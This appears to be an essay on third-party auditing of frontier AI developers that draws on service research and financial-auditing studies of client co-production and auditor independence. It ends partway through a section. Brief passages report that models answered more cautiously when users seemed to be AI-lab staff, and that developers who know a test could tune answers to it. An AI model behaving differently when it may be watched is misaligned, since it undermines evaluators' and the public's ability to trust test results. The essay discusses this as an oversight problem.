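# Client co-production in third-party AI auditing and the independence of the auditor

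## Who takes part in a third-party AI evaluation

A third-party AI evaluation is an examination of an AI model, or of the company that builds it, by an outside body. That body may test whether a model can break into computer systems, judge whether the evidence supports the company's own account of the risks, or check the company's security practices against a published standard. Companies mostly take part by choice and negotiate the terms of each contract separately. The field is young, and the science journalist Jacek Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard yet existed for a rigorous AI audit (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

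Three parties have a stake in the result. The developer is the company that builds the model and is assessed, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The evaluator is the outside body that does the testing or reviewing. A third-party user is anyone who relies on the result without commissioning it, such as a regulator, a business customer, an insurer or a member of the public. In most AI audits the developer is also the client, the party that engages the evaluator. A developer can be the client without paying a fee. METR, a non-profit evaluator that appears in most of the recent examples, accepts no money from AI companies but relies heavily on free model time that they supply.

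*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, gives three reasons for a developer to use an outside evaluator. The evaluator can confirm that the developer ran its own tests properly, study the same question with different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. An evaluator brought in only for extra staff is doing something close to ordinary contracting. There are also commercial reasons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a good result helps a developer win over hesitant business customers and government buyers, and might serve as evidence in court. Nearly fifty people wrote this thorough survey of the field, including several who work for evaluators, so it is well informed but not quite disinterested.

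In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gave another reason for using outside evaluators. The company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also noted in the post that it had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

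Evaluators have more mixed motives. METR describes its purpose as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. Evaluators also want to learn their trade, and Brundage and colleagues note that they choose jobs partly for the chance to try a new kind of access or analysis. Finally, they want to return to evaluate the next model, which may conflict with informing the public about the current one.

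Third-party users of an evaluation need different things from it. An insurer needs figures it can compare across companies and use to set prices. A hospital buying an AI product would rather rely on a shared assessment than run its own, and if something later goes wrong, it will want to show that it took reasonable care. A government may need evidence strong enough to hold a company to a commitment. Brundage and colleagues doubt that a single kind of audit can serve all of them equally well.

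### Testing, review and audit

People in the field use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. It helps to separate three kinds of work, because they license quite different conclusions.

Capability testing measures what a model can do. MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, asks an AI agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. By June 2026, agents could complete tasks of this kind that would take a person weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). What this capability means for safety has to be assessed separately. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models in November and found that abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure.

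A review of a risk report starts from the developer's argument. Anthropic, for example, publishes reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. The reviewer reads the report, sometimes in a fuller private version, and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR has done this for one topic, the risk from AI that carries out AI research, in two of Anthropic's reports. METR (2026) concluded in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had cited an internal survey that had problems with its sample size and framing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable to the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's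 early-warning threshold.

A reviewer can publicly disagree with the company that gave it access, but going beyond the company's material is harder. METR noted in the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that much of the February report relied on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

An audit, in the stricter sense, measures a company against criteria that exist before the auditor arrives, and ends in a conclusion others can rely on. Some leading AI developers already hire conventional security auditors for SOC 2 audits, which check a service company's handling of customer data against published criteria. Far fewer criteria exist for the dangers specific to advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that "frontier AI auditing" as they define it did not yet exist ("frontier" means general-purpose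 systems no more than a year behind the best). They still counted METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its models among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, so the line between review and audit is unclear in practice. At the lower levels, the auditor trusts much of the information the developer provides. An auditor at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the developer, but nobody yet has the technical means to work at that level.

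Cotra (2026) is more sceptical in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and she thinks the science does not yet support talk of "auditing", because developers make few structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Brundage and colleagues suggest treating a system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model, as the counterpart of a financial statement. If Cotra is right, the typical system card does not yet contain enough definite claims for an auditor to sign off.

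### Four kinds of access

How much an evaluator can do depends on what it gets to see. The usual vocabulary for describing this access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), and Brundage and colleagues use it with small changes. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, its activations are the values it computes while running, and its chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before an answer.

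| Access | What the evaluator gets | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs | Standard test sets; attempts to provoke harmful answers |
| Gray-box | A partial view inside, such as the chain of thought, the probabilities behind each word, or some activations | Attacks guided by those probabilities; reading the model's reasoning |
| White-box | The weights, the full activations and the architecture | Much stronger automated attacks; study of the mechanisms behind a behaviour |
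| Outside-the-box | Training data and methods, source code, documentation, logs, the developer's own test results | Judging how the developer built and tested the model; choosing better-aimed tests |

The two papers disagree about how to classify fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. Casper and colleagues class it as white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues list custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access. Fine-tuning matters under either classification because extra training can bring out harmful abilities that a model does not ordinarily show.

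Most leading models are "closed-weight", meaning that they run on machines the developer controls, and customers send text and receive text back. Anyone with an account therefore has black-box access to a released model. Everything else in the table stays with the developer unless the developer shares it, and an evaluator cannot obtain the weights, training records or internal test results by questioning the model. Models with published weights are a partial exception because anyone can download and examine them, though the training data and the company's internal documents usually remain private. Evaluators need the developer's permission for even black-box access to a model that is unreleased or used only in-house.

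*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and the auditor can repeat the queries at will. Casper and colleagues agree that black-box access is useful but argue that it is far from sufficient. There are too many possible inputs to test them all. An evaluator who sees only outputs cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. And a developer that knows the test in advance can adjust the answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

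These positions are compatible because one is about the minimum required and the other is about what is sufficient. But the 2024 case for black-box testing also included the claim that its results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice, which now looks weaker. Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, in which researchers kept the tasks fixed and varied the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. A model that can recognise its examiner may therefore behave differently with customers.

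Access has deepened quickly, at least for one evaluator. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access or brief access to a model before release, and that they rarely if ever saw the chain of thought, the internals or even basic training documentation. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and to a wide range of private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. This was a pilot with a single evaluator, so it is weak evidence of what access other evaluators can expect.

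The four-way scheme also puts relatively little emphasis on the developer's staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that having a million documents gets an auditor no further than having none, and that auditors chiefly need access to people. Only the developer can give an auditor access to its staff.

### Who does the work, and for how long

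Non-profits do much of the specialised testing. METR covers several kinds of risk, Apollo Research focuses on deception by models, and SecureBio focuses on biological dangers. Governments have their own bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and ten governments and blocs have belonged to an international network of such institutes. Commercial evaluators include specialist security companies such as Irregular and Gray Swan, and now a very large consultancy, Accenture, which Anthropic named as one of its evaluators in October 2026. Anthropic also said that it was in early talks with Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting open models.

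The field is still small, with probably no more than a few hundred full-time staff working specifically on frontier AI, according to Brundage and colleagues. They estimated 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. The UK institute was much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. These January figures were rough then and are probably low now, since METR reported a round of hiring in June and Accenture has entered the field. There is still a shortage, however. The Frontier Model Forum conceded in 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which no evaluator with twenty people can offer.

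The use of outside evaluators also varies by developer. In January, OpenAI and Anthropic had standing relationships with outside evaluators, Google DeepMind disclosed less about its own, and practice at Meta, Mistral and xAI varied more. Meta and Google have since joined METR's pilot. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release.

Engagements are short. The same survey found that evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks and often had days, whereas certification in aviation takes months. METR's spring pilot allowed four weeks to assess four companies. Its next large exercise, a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, was one of the deepest outside looks that any evaluator has had at a leading AI company. It ran for eleven weeks between August and October and included interviews with about fifteen employees, according to Lorica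 (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to the summary of its report in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which comes to a little over half a year of one person's work.

In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the details could accelerate other AI developers, which may be a good reason. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings relied on them, and it used that right. Readers still have to take the link between evidence and conclusion largely on METR's word.

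The developer being evaluated has a large say in which evaluators come in, which models and documents they see, which employees they meet, how long they stay and what they may publish afterwards. Even when everyone acts in good faith, the developer has the most influence over the evidence used to judge it. The question is whether an evaluator can depend on a developer this much and still reach a conclusion that an insurer or a regulator has good reason to believe.

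## What service research means by client co-production, and what it found

Experts commonly depend on their clients to get their work done. A consultant trying to improve a company's supply chain needs the company to explain how its goods move now, and may also need access to its warehouses and computer systems. Service researchers have long studied how this dependence affects the work. Most treat it as a resource for the provider to manage, and few treat it as a threat.

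Later papers on client co-production often cite *Client Co-Production in Knowledge-Intensive Business Services* (Bettencourt, Ostrom and colleagues, 2002). Co-production is the client's own contribution of information, work and decisions to the service it receives. A knowledge-intensive business service is expert work that one organisation sells to another and fits to the buyer's particular problem. Examples include management consulting, market research, custom software and accountancy. Researchers in accountancy have since studied audit clients in similar terms.

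Bettencourt and colleagues argue that co-production can profoundly affect both the quality of the service and the client's satisfaction with it. They base this on research with a single IT consulting firm and on their earlier work with other providers. This is a sensible way to learn what clients do on a project, but it is thin evidence for how much their conduct matters in other industries. The article is mainly practical advice for firms that want their clients to do their part.

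### What the client has to do

Above all, the client has to be open. Zieba and Kończyński, in *Client Co-Production in Knowledge-Intensive Business Services (KIBS)*, a later paper with nearly the same title, explain Bettencourt and colleagues' "communication openness" as a willingness to share information clearly and honestly. This can be hard because the provider may need to know about the client's strategy or daily routines, and some owners fear that the information will reach competitors. Zieba and Kończyński advise providers to bring up confidentiality themselves and to point out what the client stands to gain.

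Bettencourt and colleagues also expect the client to be knowledgeable, because openness is of little use if the client has nothing to tell. It has to be able to say what it needs, which sometimes takes technical knowledge and sometimes an understanding of how its own people work. Bonomi Santos and Spring (2015), describing the article in *Are Knowledge Intensive Business Services Really Co-produced?*, list two more responsibilities. The client must be clear about its role, so that it knows which tasks are its own, and it should help solve complications that come up during the work. Other researchers they review add that a good client chooses between the options it is offered, gives feedback, finishes its own tasks on time, and changes its own procedures if the solution requires it.

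Getting clients to do all this is a management problem, and by the early 1980s management writers had begun to describe customers as "partial employees", whose input a firm should monitor and assess as it does that of its staff. Bettencourt and colleagues similarly advise the provider to select its clients, tell them their responsibilities and socialise them into the norms of working together. Someone, usually from the provider, has to lead the project. The leader should motivate the client's staff, describe the project in a way that makes them want it, keep them informed about progress and handle conflicts with care. It also helps if the client's representatives deal with experts of similar authority.

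Unlike an employee, though, a client pays the provider. Bonomi Santos and Spring point out that many providers cannot be selective about which clients they take. Reminding clients of their duties is also tiring. The owner of a small Polish consulting firm told Zieba and Kończyński that clients often forgot it was their turn to act, even though he recorded every meeting for them. He said that if he did not keep asking about their progress, they could think he wasn't interested.

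### Participation, co-creation and cooperation

Researchers use several related terms, not always consistently. In *Customer Participation in Knowledge Intensive Business Services*, "co-production" means the joint effort of provider and client, and "customer participation" means the client's share alone. For Bonomi Santos and Spring, co-production is mainly about supplying labour and other inputs, while participation also includes feedback, joint decisions and a willingness to follow the provider's instructions. The choice of word matters little because the evidence is about the client's contribution under either name, but a reader who moves between papers has to check which sense applies.

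Value co-creation is different from co-production. The idea comes from a school of marketing theory which holds that a service has no value until somebody uses it, so the user always helps create the value. A company that ignores its consultants for three months and then uses their report to renegotiate its shipping contracts has co-created a good deal of value but co-produced almost nothing. The reverse can also happen, as when a company supplies every document the consultants ask for but never uses their report.

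Co-production also differs from being cooperative. A client can answer emails promptly, pay on time and be pleasant without adding anything to the content of the work. Zieba and Kończyński borrow two terms for this from earlier research. In a "jobbing" relationship, the client orders a defined solution and then mostly waits for it, while in a "sparring" relationship, it debates the problem with the provider. The jobbing client may be easier to deal with, but the sparring client probably has more influence on the result, for better or worse.

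### Two separate mechanisms

The argument for co-production is that it improves quality by combining what the provider and the client know. At the start of a project the provider knows its field and the client knows its own business, but the client has often never put that knowledge into words and may have only a vague idea of its problem. By working closely together, they can specify what the client needs, by when and at what price. Feedback during the work then lets the provider correct mistakes before they become expensive. Bonomi Santos and Spring call a service effective if it meets the client's needs, on time and without extra charges, and the client's knowledge affects each of these.

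In one of the three projects followed in *Customer Participation in Knowledge Intensive Business Services*, for example, a telecommunications company with about 50,000 employees hired an IT consultancy to find errors in new software before launch. The company handed over the detailed code, listed the errors it already knew of, suggested possible fixes, gave the consultancy access to its IT infrastructure and shared longer-term plans for future products. The consultancy could not have worked these things out for itself, however good it was at testing. An AI evaluator would ask for similar things.

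Satisfaction is the client's own judgment of the service, and taking part can change that judgment even when the service stays the same. Clients who take part make choices and so feel more in control of the result. Taking part also requires time and effort, and people compare what they put into a relationship with what they get out of it. People also tend to claim more of the responsibility than they give their partner after a joint success, and less after a joint failure, a pattern psychologists call the self-serving bias. These influences can have opposite effects on satisfaction, so it is not obvious in advance whether a client who helps will be more satisfied.

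### Who gets the credit

In *Psychological Implications of Customer Participation in Co-Production*, Bendapudi and Leone (2003) tested the idea about credit and blame in two experiments on American undergraduates. In the first, 124 students read six short stories in which a student named Pat bought a bookshelf, a poster frame, custom-fit jeans, a lawyer's help, a hotel room booked through a travel agent, or a weight-loss plan. In some versions the firm did all the work, and in others Pat did part of it. In the lawyer story, for example, either the lawyer or Pat drafted and mailed a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit. The purchase turned out better than expected, as expected, or worse, and the students rated how satisfied Pat would be with the firm on a nine-point scale.

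The design is clever because Pat's work never affected the outcome. The letter was fine in every version and only the size of the refund varied, so any difference in satisfaction between the versions came from who had done the work, not how well they had done it. The second experiment, with 135 students, used the same stories but let Pat choose whether to take part.

| How the purchase turned out | Effect of taking part on satisfaction with the firm, when Pat had no choice | Effect when Pat chose to take part |
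|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | Lower in all six stories | Lower in five, no significant difference in one |
| As expected | Lower in two, no significant difference in four | Lower in two, no significant difference in four |
| Worse than expected | No significant difference in any | Higher in four, no significant difference in two |

Pat gave the firm less credit for a good result that Pat had helped to produce. Pat was also easier on the firm after a bad result, but only if Pat had chosen to take part. This leniency varied a lot between the stories. In the lawyer story, a disappointing refund lowered satisfaction by 0.58 on a standardised scale if Pat had left the letter to the lawyer, but by only 0.16 if Pat had chosen to write it. For most of the purchases, people who took part also gave more weight to how the work had gone and less to the result.

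Bendapudi and Leone conclude from this that a firm that fears it will fall short of expectations might do well to encourage customers to take part, because it will probably get less of the blame. That may be sound commercial advice, but it is also a reason for caution in judging a service's quality by its clients' satisfaction, since a client that has chosen to help may forgive a poor result.

The students in these experiments were imagining someone else's purchase, and an undergraduate thinking about a bookshelf is in a different position from a company with a consulting contract. In the first experiment, only about twenty people read each version of each story, so the lack of a significant difference after a bad outcome is not strong evidence that there was none. Later work makes that part of the result look less secure. *A light in the dark* (2017) reports two experiments in which co-production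 reduced the self-serving bias, and *When co-production fails* (2020) starts from findings that customers blame themselves when a co-produced service goes wrong. Both fit better with the version of the story in which Pat had a choice. Whether the client took part freely may matter more than the client's share of the work.

### Happier clients and more strained staff

*Is Customer Participation in Value Creation a Double-Edged Sword?* (Chan, Yim and Lam, 2010) provides the best-known evidence on real customers. (Its introduction reverses Bendapudi and Leone's main result, saying that participating customers were more satisfied after a good outcome.) Chan, Yim and Lam surveyed 349 pairs at one multinational bank, 207 in Hong Kong and 142 in the United States. Each pair consisted of an employee, such as a financial adviser or loan officer, and one of that employee's customers, picked at random.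 The customers rated how much information they had shared, how many suggestions they had made, how involved they had been in decisions and how satisfied they were. The employees answered questions about stress and how much they liked their jobs.

Customers who took a larger part were more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.51. Chan and colleagues attributed this to what customers thought they had gained. Some of the gains were economic (better and more customised service, and more control over it), and some were relational (customers enjoyed the dealings and got on better with the staff). Once the analysis allowed for both, the remaining link between participation and satisfaction was 0.06, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so taking part does not seem to please people for its own sake.

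The results for employees were more mixed. They also had better relations with customers who participated, but participation was associated with more stress (a correlation of 0.42) and somewhat lower job satisfaction (-0.20). Chan and colleagues suggest this is because employees whose customers have opinions lose some control over the work, find it harder to predict what will happen, and may face demands that conflict with the bank's rules. They give the example of a customer who has read up on investments and challenges the adviser to produce a better-performing portfolio. They describe power as moving from the employee to the customer, and count this among the customer's gains.

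These results varied somewhat with cultural outlook. Customers who put the group before the individual saw less economic benefit and more relational benefit in taking part. Employees comfortable with hierarchy felt less of the added stress, although Chan and colleagues had predicted they would feel more.

The customers and employees filled in their questionnaires only once, so the data cannot show whether participation led to satisfaction or whether satisfied customers had more to say to their advisers. The questions on economic value also ask customers whether they agree that "my participation helps me receive higher quality services". Customers who hardly participated would find it hard to agree, so some of the link between participation and value probably comes from the wording.

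The finding about stress is more convincing in this respect, because customers reported the participation and employees reported the stress. Still, it is a little surprising that one randomly chosen customer should reveal so much about the strain an employee feels from customers in general. The only measure that came from neither customers nor employees was the supervisor's latest appraisal of the employee, which correlated with participation at 0.31. The supervisor was rating the employee, not the advice, and Chan and colleagues did not examine whether the loans and investments were good for the people who bought them.

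In two experiments, Dong and colleagues found that greater customer participation raised satisfaction and perceived quality when customers were able to do their part, saw a benefit in it and accepted the role. When customers were not ready in these ways, the effect faded or became negative.

### When the client does not take part

All of this assumes that the client participates. Bonomi Santos and Spring noticed that many clients do not, and that providers still deliver the service. They studied three small British firms. One wrote custom software, one installed sound and video systems in churches and schools, and one designed systems to control temperature, pressure and humidity in buildings. They held 16 interviews of one to three hours each, covering everyone involved in designing, installing and supporting the products, and read specifications, quotations and emails.

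Some clients held back because they did not understand what they were buying, and others because they had little time for the project or did not care much about it. A church might send a volunteer to the first site visit mainly because the volunteer could get into the building. The volunteer would have only a vague idea of what the church needed and would not be paying for it.

The firms had three ways of coping. One was to educate the client by asking many questions and explaining the technology in simple terms. The software firm relied on this most. It showed clients mock-ups of the screens and in one case held weekly calls before writing any code. But education takes the client's time, and clients of the controls firm mostly bought on price and did not want meetings.

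When the firms could not educate a client, they relied on experience. The designer of the church sound systems took many photographs on his first visit, because approval could take months and he did not want to have to return. He sometimes laid extra cables at his own expense in case the client later asked for another control panel. The engineer at the controls firm knew that data centres need leak detection, and put it in whether or not the customer had mentioned it.

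The firms handled the remaining surprises as they arose. They explained why they had done something differently from what the client had pictured, usually made small changes for free, and quickly quoted prices for larger ones.

Bonomi Santos and Spring conclude that a provider's expertise can make up for much of the client participation that is missing. Their evidence is one-sided because the firms did not let them contact any customers, so they had to judge the results by deadlines, prices and the firms' own opinion of how well the systems worked. The study is good evidence of how providers cope, but much weaker evidence of whether the clients got what they needed.

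A provider's expertise can replace information the client has not supplied only when that information is typical of clients in general. The controls engineer could guess about leak detection because data centres are alike in that way, and an unused spare cable costs little. The consultancy that tested the telecommunications software could not have guessed what was in code it had never seen. The information a provider most needs is often peculiar to the client, and expertise cannot replace it.

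### Whose opinion counts as quality

Hardly any of this research measures the quality of expert work independently of the people who bought or sold it. Bendapudi and Leone ran experiments, but on imagined purchases whose quality they fixed in advance. Chan and colleagues studied real services but had to rely on customers' opinions of them. Research on consulting has the same difficulty. *The critical success factors in the client-consulting relationship*, a study of projects at a telecommunications firm, reports that six features of a project together accounted for 68% of the variation in people's ratings of its success. One of the six was that the consultant had worked as a partner with the project team throughout. This may well have helped, but people who think a project went well are also likely to remember the consultant as a good partner.

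*Customer Participation in Knowledge Intensive Business Services* argues that the value of taking part is a matter of perception. Its three case studies suggest that a client organisation may not have a single opinion of that value, because people at different levels of the same organisation cared about different benefits. An engineer and a finance director, for example, can differ considerably in how satisfied they are with the same project.

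Relying on opinion makes some sense here, because these researchers assume that the service is for the client. If a company buys warehouse software and its staff find that it does what they need, their opinion is close to the right measure of its quality. Bettencourt and colleagues say that managing clients better will bring more efficient operations, better solutions and a lasting competitive advantage for the provider. These benefits go to the two parties to the contract. On this view, good work serves the client's goals and doesn't have to satisfy anyone else.

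The argument about knowledge and quality depends on the same assumption. A client that misleads its supply-chain consultant will get a worse supply chain, so it has good reason to be honest, and its main reason to withhold information is the fear of leaks. Clients can even welcome criticism. One of the five clients whom Zieba and Kończyński interviewed praised the consultant for saying when an idea was bad, explaining why and proposing something else. That client heard the criticism privately and could use it to avoid a mistake, but might have felt differently if the consultant had been going to publish it.

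If the client and the expert disagree, the client decides. A developer at the software firm told Bonomi Santos and Spring that the firm would warn a customer about a bad idea, but in the end "you do it the way they want", since the customer was paying for something made just for them. This rule is reasonable for custom software, because the customer will have to live with the result.

Relying on the client's specifications is less reasonable when somebody else will use the result. The controls firm often worked for contractors building clean rooms and cold rooms for other companies. It had little access to the people who would use the rooms, and the specifications it received reflected the contractor's interests as much as the users'. Bonomi Santos and Spring treat this as a case of missing information, which the engineer's experience could partly supply. But an engineer who knew exactly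 what the users wanted would still have been working for the contractor.

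## Financial auditing studied as a co-produced service

Financial auditors are in much the same position as that engineer. A company prepares accounts of what it owns, owes and earns, and an accounting firm checks them and gives an opinion on whether they are fairly stated. Investors and lenders rely on the opinion, but most of them never deal with the auditor. The accounting researcher Gimbar wrote in Insight Magazine that management pays the auditor, who is supposed to protect the public interest, yet auditors in practice talk about having a client-service role.

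In *Understanding financial auditing from a service perspective*, Knechel, Thomas and Driskill (2020) start from the service research described above, whereas most writing on this problem treats closeness to the client as a danger. They argue that an audit is a service, so the client has to help produce it. Because clients differ, audits vary much more than manufactured goods do, and standardising the process may not improve it. Friction between working with the client and staying independent of it is therefore inherent in auditing. Since the audit needs the client's cooperation, they argue, trying to maximise independence may unexpectedly make the audit worse.

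This is not a case against independence, though it is easy to read as one. In their later summary, *Financial Auditing as an Economic Service*, Driskill, Knechel and Thomas (2022) called the auditor's independence necessary and questioned only "excessive" standardisation. The 2020 paper is theoretical, built from other people's research on services. The evidence from actual audits is good for the early parts of the argument but thinner for the later ones.

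### Why the client has to take part

An auditor checking whether a manufacturer's unsold stock is worth what the accounts state needs someone at the company to find the records, open the warehouse and explain why management thinks last year's model will still sell. The auditor can confirm a few things with outsiders, such as a balance with the company's bank. But most of the records exist only at the company, and only management can give its reasons for an estimate.

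Guénin-Paracini, Malsch and Tremblay observed audits in the field and interviewed people involved. They distinguish an auditor's willingness to report errors, the focus of most of the debate about independence, from the auditor's ability to find them. They found that this ability depends largely on whether the audited company's employees want to cooperate. Audit teams work to create and maintain that desire, and official rules can do little to replace it.

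Clients seem to see the work similarly. Dela Cruz, Dyball and Patel (2025), in *Audit as coproduction of auditors and clients*, interviewed 24 audit partners and 26 chief financial officers and controllers (a controller runs a company's accounting). Both groups said they create the audit together, each contributing skills the other lacks. Dela Cruz and colleagues also found that the client's contribution helps the auditor exercise professional scepticism, the habit of withholding a conclusion until the evidence supports it. It is hard to question an estimate well without knowing how the client arrived at it.

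The interviews took place in the Philippines. *Examining the role of auditor-audit firm and auditor-client relationships*, the thesis that contains the study, explains that the country has fully adopted the international auditing standards, so the findings may apply in other countries that use them. It also notes that the US audit regulator has repeatedly complained that auditors there are not sceptical enough. These complaints make the Philippines a good place to look for problems, but they also mean that the interviews do not reliably show how common those problems are elsewhere.

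### How much audits differ, and what client help saves

An auditor gains noticeably from having audited a particular company before. Causholli (2015) used internal records from a large international accounting firm and found that the firm needed fewer hours for clients it had served repeatedly. Most of the reduction came early in the relationship and was in senior staff's hours, while junior staff learned little from one year to the next. There was some sign that hours rose again in very long relationships.

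Gaeremynck, Willekens and Knechel studied working papers from the Belgian arm of one of the Big Four, the world's four largest accounting firms. According to the summary by Duiverman and Nolder (2016), they found that audits were less efficient when the client had prepared more of the audit work, although one might expect this to reduce the effort an audit takes. They also found that audits were less efficient when the auditors did some of the work before the year-end or finished outside the busy season, and more efficient when the same partner had been in charge for longer.

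One possible explanation is that auditors have to check what the client prepared as well as do their own work. Another is that companies with difficult accounts prepare more. Duiverman and Nolder suggest that the extra effort could make the audit more effective, and that this might outweigh the lost efficiency. Aobdia, Choudhary and Newberger (2024) provide some support for this on the timing of the work. In *The Economics of Audit Production*, they found that audits were more effective when teams spent more time on them before the final phase, so starting early may be worthwhile even if it takes more hours. It remains unclear whether the same is true of work prepared by the client, which matters most for co-production.

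Audits do seem to cost less when the client is better qualified. In *Client Employee Training and Audit Efficiency*, Friedrich, Knechel and colleagues studied a large sample of private Belgian companies. Companies that spent one standard deviation more on staff training paid about 3.4% less in audit fees and received their audit reports sooner. This need not contradict the Big Four result, because the two studies measured different things. A client that understands its own accounts may be more useful to an auditor than one that takes over part of the auditor's job.

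Friedrich and colleagues found no association between training and audit quality. Quality is hard to measure, so client skill may still affect it. Still, in the one large sample here that covers both efficiency and quality, audits of more capable clients were cheaper and faster but not better.

The fact that audits differ is also fairly weak support for the claim that standardisation may not help. Auditors could apply the same minimum set of tests to every company and still vary the rest of their work. Investors also need some uniformity to compare audit opinions across companies. Knechel (2025), in *The ‘Conventional Wisdom’ of Auditing*, still raises standardisation as one of the issues the profession should reconsider. I think a stronger reason to doubt that standardisation helps is that clients learn the standard procedures too.

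### Clients who used to be auditors

Accountants often begin their careers at an accounting firm and then move to a company's finance department, where they deal with auditors again. Daoust and Malsch (2020), in *When the Client Is a Former Auditor*, interviewed 36 people who had made this move. As chief accountants, controllers or financial analysts, they were the main contacts for the junior and senior auditors who did the fieldwork. The interviews took place in Canada, according to *Auditors' Career Transitions*, the Daoust thesis on which the paper is based. The interviewees influenced their audits in six ways.

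Filtering starts before the auditors arrive. The interviewees knew what an auditor would look for, so they numbered and cross-referenced everything in their files. One said the auditors "just have to verify them and flip the pages", which saved a lot in fees. Another sent the auditors any new type of transaction in advance, with the company's analysis, and offered to change the treatment before the quarter ended so that nobody would have to record a difference. Correcting an error this way is good, but it also keeps the error out of the record. Daoust and Malsch think these auditees were betting that auditors would ask for no more than their protocols required. The better a client knows a standard procedure, the safer that bet is. Casper and colleagues had a similar worry about AI developers who know a test in advance.

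Bonding is friendlier and less deliberate. One interviewee called the audit "my best two weeks of the year" because it felt like being back with old friends. Another, who had left the audit firm three months earlier, had dinner with the audit team while working late and had to keep reminding himself that he was no longer an auditor. Bonding can influence employees as well as auditors, since an employee who wants to please the auditors may neglect the company's interests.

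The interviewees also ended up teaching junior auditors, who asked them about the company and sometimes about why the auditors were carrying out a procedure and what they should be looking for. Some audit teams tried to hand part of their work to the interviewees. One interviewee fought this every year, saying he would supply documents but would not do the auditors' calculations.

Client staff coach auditors by watching them work and giving them feedback. One interviewee had led the audit before joining the client, and agreed with the audit partner to keep training his successor. Another was audited by two people he had once supervised. When they were heading in the wrong direction, he told them "you don't need to go there". He believed he was making the audit more efficient, and he may have been. But a controller with something to hide would say the same thing, and a junior auditor he had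 trained would find it hard to tell the difference.

If none of this worked, the interviewees questioned the auditors' requests and conclusions. One complained that the auditors were testing all of the company's revenue although its billing was very simple. Two described persuading auditors to change their calculations of a misstatement. Another already knew his former firm's view of the matter in dispute, and compared this to playing cards when everyone is showing their hand.

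Finally, they monitored the auditors' conduct. They followed progress almost daily, complained about papers returned in a mess, and contacted the managers of junior auditors whose requests they thought pointless. In one case the manager called back to apologise.

Daoust and Malsch group the six into three pairs: setting the ground, training and regulating. To judge an audit, it is more useful to ask whether each one gives the auditor evidence or changes how the auditor interprets it.

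| Way of influencing | Supplies evidence | Steers judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Yes: complete, well-ordered files | Yes: the client chooses what the auditor sees first and may not see at all |
| Bonding | Only indirectly, by making people readier to talk | Yes: it is harder to challenge a friend |
| Teaching | Yes, when the subject is the company and its systems | Yes, when the subject is how to audit |
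| Coaching | Little | Yes: the client suggests where to look and where not to |
| Questioning | Sometimes: an objection may contain a fact the auditor lacked | Yes: this is its purpose |
| Monitoring | No | Yes: through pressure on time and on junior staff |

All six can steer the auditor's judgment, and the two that supply the most evidence steer it through the same acts that supply the evidence. An auditor who accepts a well-ordered file also accepts the client's ordering. This supports the claim by Knechel and colleagues that friction is part of the service. It supports the claim better than cases of corrupt clients would, because most of the people described here seem to have thought they were being helpful.

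The influence falls mainly on junior staff, which makes it harder to detect. If a junior auditor does not collect something, it never enters the audit file, and the more experienced people who review the file do not know it is missing. Daoust and Malsch recommend that senior auditors deal with such clients more often, that firms train juniors to depend less on these clients, and that auditors also question employees who have never worked in auditing. The last suggestion seems particularly good, though it requires the company to make those employees available.

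These people may have exaggerated their influence, since they were describing it themselves and often felt somewhat superior to the auditors. They also knew far more about auditing than most clients do. One said her colleagues without audit experience did not know they could say no to an auditor.

### Whether cooperation weakens doubt

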